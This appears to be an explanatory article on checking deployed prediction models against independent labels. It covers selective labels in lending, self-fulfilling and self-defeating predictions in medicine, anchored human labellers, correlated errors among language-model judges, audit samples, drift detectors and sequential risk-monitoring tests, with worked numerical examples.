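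Suppose a lender gets 6,000 applications a year from employees and 4,000 from self-employed people. Its model gives employees a 95% chance of repaying and the self-employed a 75% chance, and both figures are right at launch. The lender needs a chance of at least 85% to break even, so it approves every employee and rejects everyone else. A few years later, a new law makes clients pay their bills on time. Self-employed incomes become steadier, and 93% of self-employed applicants would now repay.

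The lender's records don't show this. The model predicts that 95% of borrowers will repay, and 95% do, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But across all 10,000 applicants, the average predicted repayment rate is 87% and the true rate is 94.2%.

If employees had become riskier instead, the lender would soon have noticed more defaults. Its labels can show that the model now approves too many people who default, but not that it now rejects too many who would repay. Tests on past loans have a similar flaw. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that evaluating lending models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents the models' accuracy for all applicants.

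Reweighting the labelled cases doesn't work here, because the lender has no self-employed borrowers to give more weight to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even if the data include everything that influenced the decision. Usually the data leave some of those influences out. For example, a doctor may order a test because a patient looks ill, and the database has no field for that. Among patients with identical records, those tested are then more likely to have the disease than those who were not.

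Without further assumptions, the lender can calculate only a range. The employees who repay make up 57% of all applicants, so the overall repayment rate is between 57% (if no self-employed applicants would repay) and 97% (if all would). If the lender is confident that the self-employed repayment rate is between 70% and 95%, the range narrows to 85–95%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise derives only ranges when a judge knew more than the records contain. To get exact estimates, it has to assume that selection depended only on recorded facts and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected.

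*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses such ranges in training. Its method scores the model on real outcomes for approved applicants and on a pessimistic estimate for rejected ones. The paper proves that the resulting model stays closer to the one that full labels would give when fewer applicants are rejected or the ranges are narrower. In a simulated lending market, the model performed almost as well as one trained with every label. But the guarantee depends on the ranges containing the true rates, so it would not cover a lender that still believed the self-employed rate was between 70% and 80%, because the true rate was outside that range.

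### Predictions that change the outcome

Even a complete set of labels can depend on the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a customer it considers risky, which makes the customer more likely to default. Ordinary risk is an average over a distribution of cases that is the same whichever model is in use. Performative risk uses the distribution D(θ) that results from using the model with parameters θ:

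PR(θ) = average of L(y, f_θ(x)) over cases drawn from D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with an input x that is either 1 or −1. The model predicts the outcome with probability 1/2 + θx, while the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where ε is the strength of the prediction's influence on the outcome. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. If nobody uses the model, the outcome occurs in 70% of cases with x = 1. A model trained on those cases predicts 70%, and its use raises the true rate to 75%. After repeated retraining, the prediction and the true rate converge at 76.7%, so the labels match the predictions even though the model's use caused 6.7 percentage points of that rate.

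Perdomo and colleagues call this state performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes the model. A performatively stable model need not have the lowest error. In the example, a model that predicted 90% would push the true rate up to 80% and have a lower average squared error (0.170 against 0.179), because it makes outcomes more predictable. A model can therefore score well on fresh labels partly because it influences the outcomes it predicts.

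In medicine, by contrast, a model's predictions usually make the predicted outcome less likely. A correct warning leads to treatment, and if the treatment works, the warning looks like a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published hospital model. For each untreated patient the model flagged, they assumed a doctor would step in with some probability. If the doctor stepped in and the patient had come to harm in the real data, they changed the label to "no harm" with a second probability, representing how often the treatment worked. As both probabilities approached 1, the c-statistic fell from 0.86 to 0.24, even though the model's predictions were as good as before.

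A score of 0.24 is far worse than guessing, because the patients with the highest risk scores had become the least likely to come to harm. This is an extreme case, since few real treatments work nearly every time. But a milder version would look just like drift, and a hospital might switch off a model whose score had fallen because it was saving patients.

Suppose a model raises an alarm for 100 of 1,000 patients, and doctors respond by treating 50 patients they would otherwise have left alone:

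| | Patients | Would get worse without the model | Get worse with the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| No alarm | 900 | 20 | 20 |

The model's precision, the share of alarms that are justified, is really 40% but appears to be 10%. It identifies 40 of the 60 patients who would get worse, or 67%, but appears to identify only 10 of 30. Ansari and colleagues correct the precision with

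precision = P(D|A) − CE / P(A)

where P(D|A) is the share of patients with an alarm who got worse, P(A) is the share of patients with an alarm, and CE is the model's effect on the overall rate of harm. Here the model prevented harm in 30 of 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.03 and the formula gives 0.10 + 0.03/0.10, or 40%.

To calculate CE, the hospital must know how well the treatment works. In the example, treatment lowers the risk of the 50 additional patients by 60 percentage points on average. If the hospital wrongly believed the reduction was 70 points, it would estimate the precision at 45%. The correction recovered the true figures in the researchers' simulations, but they acknowledge that it rests on the untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor affects both who gets treated and who gets worse. The correction also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alarms.

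Older models can cause the same problem for newer ones. *The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show that researchers can get paradoxical results if they ignore the warning systems already in use there. If a new model correctly identifies a patient whom the old system's alarm saved, the records will count this as a mistake. Scotland's health service faces this difficulty whenever it updates its score for the risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* points out that family doctors can see the existing score and may act on it.

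A harmful model can also appear to perform better after deployment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and stops treating patients with a poor outlook, most of whom have fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

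Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Six-month survival is 60% for slow-growing tumours. For fast-growing tumours, it is 50% with radiotherapy and 30% without. When patients with fast-growing tumours stop receiving radiotherapy, overall survival falls from 55% to 45%, while the c-statistic rises from 0.55 to 0.65. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because its use has widened the gap in survival between the two tumour groups.

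van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, its use has not changed outcomes at all. Their proofs cover a simple setting in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Even so, the result is a warning against treating stable calibration as the goal for a medical alarm. It would be an excellent sign in a weather forecast, but in an alarm it may mean that nobody benefits.

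### Labellers who have seen the prediction

An organisation can save effort by showing people the model's answer and asking them to correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people who assigned themes to quotes from community discussions. In the main experiment, groups of five labelled 200 quotes about vaccines and health. Some had no help, while others saw themes suggested by a language model. A theme counted as correct if at least three of the five chose it.

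Without suggestions, the majority agreed with 40% of the themes that OpenAI's GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, agreement rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were displayed. Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of labels to grade GPT-4 on the F1 score, which combines the share of its themes that were right with the share of the right themes it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were identical.

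The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn about the community. Without them, the majority found that people in four quotes based their vaccine decisions on data, but with them the number was 19.

These tasks were subjective, and some suggestions may have pointed people to a theme they had overlooked. Specialists reading X-rays might also be harder to sway than paid online workers. But the experiment gives little reason to think that showing predictions is worth the risk, because the suggestions didn't save time. People took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to say whether the suggestions were helpful.

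The labeller can also influence the model. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and plans treatment, and these actions appear in the records that the model uses. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports that an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, had a c-statistic of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning, it was 0.47, no better than chance. The labels may have been sound, but much of the model's score apparently came from records of actions doctors took because they already suspected sepsis.

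### Other models as judges

Many organisations now use language models to check the output of other models. A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the model it checks. Suppose a model gets 60 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong and a judge gets 50 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 3 cases and they will disagree in about 104. Counting each disagreement as a model error gives an apparent error rate of 10.4%, which is higher than the true rate of 6%. If they are both wrong in 40 cases, they disagree in only 30, and the apparent error rate falls to 3% because shared errors do not show up as disagreements.

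Language models share many mistakes, so even an accurate model is not necessarily a safe substitute for independent ground truth. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Using one model's answers in place of the correct ones overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company.

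Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. The panel was right in 72.0% of cases, against 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for nine equally good judges with independent errors. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Even when they agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

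Newer models with a different design show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two models that grade answers by returning probabilities instead of writing text. In the cases where one of them, Jev, was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the grades given by three language models repeated its mistake, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

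Some of these shared mistakes may not be failures of the judges. Rao and Callison-Burch note that unstated conventions among the human graders could explain why most of the models graded more harshly. In most of the tests, the models also had different instructions from the humans. But whatever the cause, if an organisation wants to estimate how often people would disagree with its model, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that people would agree too.

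Labels taken from radiology reports are an intermediate case. A hospital that wants to check a model for chest X-rays may have thousands of radiologists' reports but no field that records whether each patient had pneumonia. It can use a language model to extract a yes or no from each report. The judgement comes from a radiologist who examined the image, so these labels are much more independent than a second model's reading of the same X-ray. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations on health data, lists both expert readings and labels produced by algorithms as labels that can be biased, and asks dataset publishers to explain how they generated their labels.

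Labels extracted from radiology reports are not always independent of the X-ray model. If the radiologist saw the model's output before writing the report, the label may repeat it. If developers trained the model on labels from the same report reader, the model may make the same errors as the reader. For example, if the reader labels "pneumonia has cleared" as pneumonia, the model would learn to find pneumonia in healed lungs, and the reader's labels would then count those false alarms as correct.

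If the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the model's and their rate stays constant, the labels can still reveal drift. For example, if the reader is wrong in 5% of cases and the model's error rate rises from 6% to 10%, the measured error rate rises from 10.4% to 14%. The measured rate is too high, but it shows most of the increase. A hospital can test both assumptions by having a person check a random sample of reports without seeing either program's answer. This check would not reveal what the radiologist missed. The hospital would need a more accurate scan or a later diagnosis to find that.

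### Audit samples and randomised exceptions

Random selection is the simplest way to choose cases independently of the model. An insurer can randomly select fields for crop cutting, and a hospital can randomly select scans for specialists to read without seeing the model's output. Such an audit sample costs money but doesn't change any decision about a patient or a farmer.

Many organisations already have staff review some cases, but often only those in which the model has low confidence. This is a sensible way to catch individual errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are because it leaves out confident mistakes. An organisation that reviews 500 cases a month can correct this without adding reviews, by drawing some of the 500 at random and mixing them in with the others so that reviewers can't tell which is which.

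An audit sample isn't enough if the outcome exists only after a particular decision. The lender can't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid unless it grants the loan. It could approve a random sample of the applicants its model would reject, say 2%. That would be 80 of the 4,000 self-employed applicants, with each of the 80 representing 50. If 74 of them repay, the lender can estimate that about 3,700 of the 4,000 would have. Adding the 5,700 employees who repaid gives an overall repayment rate of 94%, close to the true 94.2%.

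Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $150 and a default costs it $850, which fits the break-even point of 85%. If the self-employed still repay only 75% of the time, each exception loses $100 on average, and 80 of them cost $8,000 a year. But if 93% would repay, each rejection forgoes an average profit of $80, or $320,000 a year for all 4,000. The potential gain is so much larger than the cost because the change in repayment is large. A lender looking for a smaller change would need more exceptions to detect it and would gain less from finding it.

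The exceptions must also get the same treatment as other loans. If staff know that a borrower failed the model's test, they may send more reminders or lend a smaller amount, and the repayment rate will no longer show what would happen under normal lending.

To check accuracy without the model's influence on outcomes, a hospital can withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients and compare its predictions with their outcomes. It can also run the model silently before launch, storing predictions without showing them to anyone. Silent running works only until the model is in use, so it can't detect drift years later.

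An easier step is to record which predictions staff saw and how they responded. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated the use of models on 130,000 intensive care admissions and concluded that hospitals may have to keep such records. In one scenario, a model predicting death was less accurate because developers had trained it after a kidney-injury model was already in use. At a fixed setting that caught 90% of deaths, it lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classed as low-risk. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, according to the researchers, most proposed remedies rely on knowing when predictions affected care. Without such records, analysts can't separate treated patients from false alarms, though the records don't make the labels independent.

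Physical measurements avoid anchoring, since a scale gives the same crop weight whatever the satellite model predicted. Administrative records already exist, but they are independent only if the model does not affect what gets recorded. Arrest records are not independent of a model used to decide where police patrol, because police make more arrests where they patrol more.

### When exceptions are unethical

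The lender pays most of the cost of its exceptions, although a borrower who defaults is also left with debt and a damaged credit record. Releasing a randomly chosen defendant whom a judge considers dangerous puts other people at risk without their consent. Withholding an alarm may lead to a patient's death. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that high stakes make careful evaluation essential but also complicate it.

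Ansari and colleagues describe withholding predictions as a randomised trial that never ends. Withholding them may be acceptable at first, because nobody knows whether the alarm helps. Once doctors rely on the alarm and it becomes part of standard care, patients whose alarms are withheld may get less attention than they would have had before the model existed. Withholding predictions is the most direct way to check that an alarm still works, but it becomes harder to justify as the evidence for the alarm gets stronger.

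One compromise is to make exceptions only where the model's score is close to the threshold, since neither decision is clearly better there. These exceptions do little harm but provide information only about borderline cases. They would not have helped the lender assess self-employed applicants, whose predicted chance of 75% was well below its limit of 85%.

Ordinary practice sometimes provides useful variation without a designed experiment. If a court assigns cases to judges by lot and some judges release more people than others, the defendants released by lenient judges provide some evidence about those whom strict judges would have detained. Hospitals that introduce alarms on different wards at different times allow a similar comparison. These comparisons are less reliable than a designed experiment because judges and wards may differ in other ways. Comparing judges also can't provide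 evidence about people whom every judge would detain.

An exception is easier to defend when the label requires only an extra measurement. A doctor can offer a blood test to a random sample of patients the model classifies as healthy, with their consent. The test may cause some worry and lead to unnecessary follow-up, but it doesn't deprive anyone of treatment. A surgical biopsy would be harder to justify, so the hospital might have to rely on later diagnoses, which arrive more slowly and miss illnesses that are never detected.

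### When the truth is disputed or indirect

Experts sometimes disagree even when none of them has seen a prediction. In one set of essays by language learners used by Rao and Callison-Burch, a grader matched the rounded average of the other graders only 51.4% of the time. A model that scored 51% against such labels would do about as well as a human grader.

The right response depends on why the experts disagree. If the question has a factual answer, such as whether a shadow on a scan is cancer, it is worth waiting for a biopsy or follow-up scan that can settle it. If the experts disagree about what a label such as "good essay" means, later evidence won't help. Several people should then label each case independently, and the organisation should keep the individual labels as well as the majority view. Disagreeing with a three-to-two majority should count less against the model than disagreeing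 with a unanimous vote. To track drift, the organisation should keep the instructions and the mix of labellers the same, or it may mistake the effect of new labellers for a change in the model's accuracy.

Official definitions change too. In 2016 international guidelines replaced the criteria for sepsis, and models trained on the old criteria have performed erratically against the new ones, according to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*. A hospital could apply both definitions to the same patients for a few months. If the model still does well under the old definition, the change explains its worse performance under the new one.

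A label can meet all three conditions and still measure the wrong thing. Some health systems estimate how much care patients need from how much their care has cost. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but one has worse access to doctors, so less is spent on its care. A model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate this group's needs, and new cost figures will match its predictions even if they are fully independent of the model.

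More data of the same kind cannot reveal this bias either. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests comparing the label with other indicators of health, or examining a subset of records much more closely. For the cost model, doctors could assess a few hundred randomly chosen patients from each group without knowing their costs or scores. If the two groups were equally ill at the same cost, the result would support using cost as a proxy for illness. If not, the health system could use the difference to estimate roughly how far to adjust the proxy.

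A proxy that was sound when developers chose it can also drift. Better access to doctors would change the relationship between cost and illness, just as a change in Google's search engine may have altered the relationship between searches and flu. An organisation that monitors its model with a proxy therefore has to check the proxy against the outcome itself from time to time, at least for a small sample. Naveed and colleagues include validating proxies among their priorities for monitoring research, and the evidence on monitoring in general is thin. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in live use.

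## Detecting drift with a small labelled sample

An organisation that wants to check its model against independent labels has to decide how many to pay for. The number depends mainly on how small a loss of accuracy it wants to detect. Labelling fewer than a hundred randomly chosen cases can be enough to detect a large loss, but a small one may take thousands.

### How many labels a check needs

Suppose a model's error rate was p₀ at launch and an analyst wants to know whether it has risen to p₁. The analyst labels n randomly chosen cases and raises an alarm if the share of errors is above a threshold. A model that is as good as ever may make unusually many errors in the sample, which causes a false alarm. A model that has got worse may do well in the sample by luck. A common compromise accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a rise to p₁. Statisticians call this a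 one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The threshold then has to be 1.645 standard errors above p₀ and 0.842 standard errors below p₁, which requires

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a rise from 6% to 14%, the top of the fraction is 0.683 and the bottom is 0.08, so n is 73. Smaller rises need far more labels:

| Error rate at launch | Error rate now | Random labels needed |
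|---|---|---|
| 6% | 14% | 73 |
| 6% | 10% | 260 |
| 6% | 8% | 960 |
| 6% | 7% | 3,670 |

Halving the rise in error rate to be detected nearly quadruples the number of labels needed. The volume of predictions hardly matters, so a bank that scores ten million payments a month needs about as many labels as one that scores ten thousand.

The formula is only approximate for small samples. With 73 labels, the alarm goes off at eight errors, and the exact false-alarm rate is 7%. With 80 labels and an alarm at nine errors, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the power is just over 80%.

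The formula also treats the old error rate as known exactly. If the 6% comes from 1,000 held-out cases, it has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points. Allowing for that uncertainty, an eight-point rise takes about 77 labels to detect, barely more than before. But a two-point rise takes roughly 8,000 labels instead of 960, and no number of new labels could detect a 1.5-point rise with the same reliability. An organisation that expects to look for small rises in error therefore needs a large test set at launch.

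Drift that affects only a small group is easier to detect by sampling that group separately. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients are on dialysis, and the model's error rate rises from 6% to 14% for them but stays at 6% for everyone else. The overall rate rises only to 6.4%, and the hospital would need to label about 22,000 randomly chosen cases to detect that. If it samples only dialysis patients, it needs 73. It can still estimate the overall error rate by sampling the other patients too and weighting each group by its share of all patients.

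Testing ten groups takes more than ten times 73 labels, because each test adds a chance of a false alarm. With a Bonferroni correction to correct for this, each group needs about 128 labels. The hospital also has to choose the groups in advance, and it may not think of the one that matters.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If a hospital tests a fresh sample every month and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the hospital instead adds each new label to a running total and tests the total again, this chance rises more slowly because successive totals share most of their labels, but a false alarm is still almost certain eventually.

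Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with simulated data whose true average was always 0.6. They used the usual lower confidence limit, which should be above the true average only 10% of the time. It met this standard when they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as the data arrived, it had soon been too high at least once in more than 10% of runs.

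An analyst can limit false alarms from repeated checks by dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among them. One scheme gives check number i a share of 6/(π²i²), because these shares never add up to more than 1, however many checks there are. But the tenth check's share is only 0.6%, so a total allowance of 10% leaves 0.06% for that check. The monitor then misses rises that it could have detected. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that such corrections are wasteful because they do not account for how much successive tests have in common.

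### Early error-rate detectors

Researchers who study data streams had been checking error rates continuously for years, mostly with simpler rules. The best-known is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), it was the first to separate a warning level from a drift level. After i labelled cases, DDM calculates the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard error:

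s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

It also stores p_min and s_min, the values at the point where p_i + s_i was lowest. As *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) sets out, DDM gives a warning when

p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

and declares drift when the left side reaches p_min + 3 s_min. At the warning level, the operator starts to train a replacement while the old model continues to make predictions. *From XAI to MLOps* associates the two levels with 95% and 99% confidence, but those percentages describe a single check, and DDM checks after every label.

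Suppose a model has made 60 errors in 1,000 cases, and this is its best point so far. Then s_min is 0.75 percentage points, the warning level is 7.5% and the drift level is about 8.25%. If the error rate jumps to 14%, DDM typically declares drift after about 230 more labels, but it takes about 630 if the jump comes after 10,000 cases with the same 6% error rate. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes that DDM can become insensitive over long periods because it averages all errors since the last drift.

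Later methods were designed to react faster. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) counts the cases between consecutive errors. At an error rate of 6%, the average gap is about 17 cases, and at 14% it is about 7. EDDM adds two standard deviations to the average gap and divides the result by the highest value that sum has reached. It gives a warning when the ratio falls below 0.95 and declares drift below 0.90. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026), a review of 15 detectors, recommends EDDM over DDM for gradual changes and DDM for sudden ones. It adds that noise makes EDDM prone to false alarms.

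Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, limits how far back the average reaches. It compares the error rate in an older window of cases with the rate in a newer one and discards the older cases if the rates differ by more than chance would explain. *Automatic Learning to Detect Concept Drift* (2021) explains that ADWIN adjusts the sizes of the windows automatically. The window grows while the error rate is stable, which makes the estimate more precise, and shrinks after a change.

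Drift detectors such as DDM (Drift Detection Method) suit electricity forecasts, where the true demand soon becomes known for every prediction. They suit a hospital less well if it pays a specialist for each label. The hospital could run DDM only on an audit sample, but it would have no firm limit on the number of false alarms.

### An alarm that allows continuous checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that an operator can check after every label without raising the false-alarm rate above a chosen limit. It uses the running risk, the average of the model's expected loss over all t labelled cases since launch:

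R̄_t = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_t) / t

The operator calculates an upper bound U on the original risk from the held-out cases, and a lower bound L_t on the running risk from the new labels. The operator also chooses a tolerance ε, such as five percentage points, below which a loss of accuracy isn't worth acting on. The alarm goes off when

L_t > U + ε

An ordinary confidence limit is reliable only at one preset sample size, so L_t comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once with a given probability. If the running risk is within the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if U is below the original risk or L_t is above the running risk at some point. If the operator allows a 2.5% chance of each error, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

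The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, which rules out some measures of financial loss. It doesn't depend on the kind of drift, and one version of the test allows the distribution to keep changing. The labelled cases must still be representative, because a test on approved borrowers alone would track the error rate only for that group.

This protection delays the alarm. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 held-out cases, which put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. They set the tolerance at five points, so the alarm couldn't go off until L_t was about 7.5 points above the measured rate. They also detected harmful shifts more often, and with fewer labels, when they used bounds that account for how much the losses vary instead of a standard worst-case bound.

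Harmless changes do not trigger the test's alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it batches of 50 images that had been blurred, crossed with a zigzag line or shifted to one side. Only the shifted digits consistently raised the network's error rate enough to trigger the alarm, although a person would find them the easiest to read.

Podkopaev and Ramdas compared their test with another sequential method, the conformal test martingale, which checks for any sign that the cases no longer come from a single distribution. When a harmful shift was present from the first live case, this method did not detect it, because the live cases all came from the same distribution. A monitor that compares the new error rate with the rate before launch can detect such a shift. The open-source library MAPIE now includes a version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's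 test, which, according to its documentation, needs at least some labelled data.

### Drift that begins late

A running average reacts slowly if drift begins after a long good period. Suppose the error rate is 6% for the first t₀ labels, then jumps to 14%, and the tolerance is two points. After m further labels the running risk is

(0.06 t₀ + 0.14 m) / (t₀ + m)

which passes 8% only when m is more than a third of t₀. After 1,000 good labels that takes 333 more, and after 10,000 it takes 3,333. Even then the running risk has only just reached the limit, and the lower bound takes longer to follow. A model with a long record of success can therefore fail for months before the alarm goes off.

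One remedy is to start a new test at every label and raise the alarm as soon as any of them does. Tests that begin after the change include no earlier cases to dilute the evidence of drift. But the guarantee against false alarms is much weaker. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed only to be at least 1/δ labels, which is 20 labels when δ is 5%. An operator who wants at least 10,000 labels between false alarms on average has to set δ at 0.01%, so each test needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

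*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) applies a change-detection method to the same problem and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter the more the risk has risen. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a test based on betting against the claim that the model is still within its limit. Tests of this kind assess the current risk instead of the average since launch, so they suit an operator who needs to know about a brief failure.

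A simpler option is to restart the running average on a fixed date, such as every quarter. The operator then has to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the restarts. If the limit is 5% over five years of quarterly restarts, each quarter gets 0.25%.

### Adding a second model's labels

A few true labels give a noisy estimate of the error rate. A second model, such as a larger language model, can label thousands of cases cheaply, but it may share the first model's mistakes. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the second model's predictions as synthetic labels for many cases, then use the true labels to measure and remove the bias the synthetic labels introduce.

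Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the synthetic labels on 8% of 10,000 unaudited cases. An expert also labels a random audit sample of 200 cases. By the expert's labels the model is wrong on 14% of them, but by the synthetic labels it is wrong on only 8.5%. The synthetic labels therefore understate the error rate by 5.5 percentage points in the audit sample, and the corrected estimate is

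8% + (14% − 8.5%) = 13.5%

An organisation that relied on the second model alone would have estimated an error rate of 8% and perhaps taken no action.

The estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor. The audited cases are a random sample, so the synthetic error rate is on average the same among them as among the other cases. The 8% and the 8.5% therefore cancel out on average, leaving the true error rate. The estimate stays unbiased if drift has also made the second model worse, because the audit measures that model's bias on current cases.

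Poor synthetic labels make the corrected estimate less precise. In the example, the expert found 28 errors in the audit sample and the synthetic labels indicated 17. If 15 cases are in both groups, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the 200 true labels alone. This is as precise as an audit with about 330 true labels. But if only three cases are in both groups, the synthetic labels are little better than guesses and the standard error rises to 3.1 points, so the organisation would get a more precise estimate from the 200 true labels alone.

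To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues multiply both synthetic error rates by a weight η:

estimate = η × (synthetic error rate, unaudited cases) + true error rate, audited cases − η × (synthetic error rate, audited cases)

Setting η = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting η = 0 uses only the true labels. The best value depends on how closely the synthetic errors match the true ones. It is about 0.8 when 15 of the errors coincide and about 0.04 when three do. The program estimates η only from earlier cases, because fitting it to the current labels could bias the result.

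Zhang and colleagues then use these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, whose limit on false alarms still holds. They tested the method with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each time step. They accepted a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high, and a stricter limit would have delayed all the alarms.

The first experiment tested the methods on an image classifier while noise was gradually added to the pictures. A larger network supplied the synthetic labels. The running risk passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test with true labels alone raised one at about step 800. A method without true labels raised no alarm.

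In the second, they monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered questions from several standard tests. From step 200 they added harder questions, chosen because another model had got them wrong. The running risk passed the limit at step 280. True labels alone led to an alarm at about step 530, and adding synthetic labels brought this forward to about step 500. This saved about 30 true labels but required running a second model on some 7,500 cases.

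Better second models produced earlier alarms. The table shows the average number of steps before the alarm, which is also the number of true labels.

| Model that supplied the synthetic labels | Alarm with η fixed at 1 | Alarm with η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

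Even with synthetic labels from GPT-4.1, the organisation would have needed about 85% as many true labels as without them. The savings are modest partly because a single corrected estimate can be below 0% or above 100%. The lower bound has to allow for this wider range, so synthetic labels help only if they reduce the noise enough to outweigh it. When the synthetic labels were very inaccurate, the version with an adjusted η did about as well as true labels alone, while the version with a fixed η could do worse.

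Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, use a second model without this correction. Their method, CDSeer, groups similar recent cases and asks experts to label a few from each group. It then copies these labels to similar cases and uses them to train an "inspector" model. A detector such as DDM raises an alarm when the deployed model and the inspector begin to disagree more often. On a dataset from the telecommunications company Ericsson, CDSeer used 99% fewer labels than an earlier method that also worked with partly labelled data, and the share of its alarms that were correct was 57.1% higher.

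CDSeer also lets experts label cases in batches at convenient times, which Pham and colleagues say companies want. But the two models can also disagree more because the inspector has got worse, and they may make the same mistakes, so estimating the actual error rate still requires a random audit sample.

### Labels that arrive late

No test of final outcomes can detect drift before the affected outcomes are known. Suppose a lender needs 73 labels to detect drift, receives 25 a month from a random sample of loans, and waits two years to learn each loan's outcome. If its model suddenly gets worse today, the first affected labels will arrive in 24 months and the test will detect the change about three months later. Collecting more labels each month could shorten those three months, but the lender would still have to wait 24 months for the first affected labels.

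In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), Solozobov notes that the lengthy checks banks run before using a new model add a further delay, so the time between suspecting a problem and confirming it can exceed six months.

The labels that arrive first can also be misleading. Fraud investigators examine the payments that a model flags, while most other payments get a label only after customers have had time to complain. If an analyst calculates last week's error rate from the labels available today, flagged payments will be heavily overrepresented. The analyst can avoid this by waiting the same number of days for every payment, or by having investigators examine a few randomly chosen unflagged payments.

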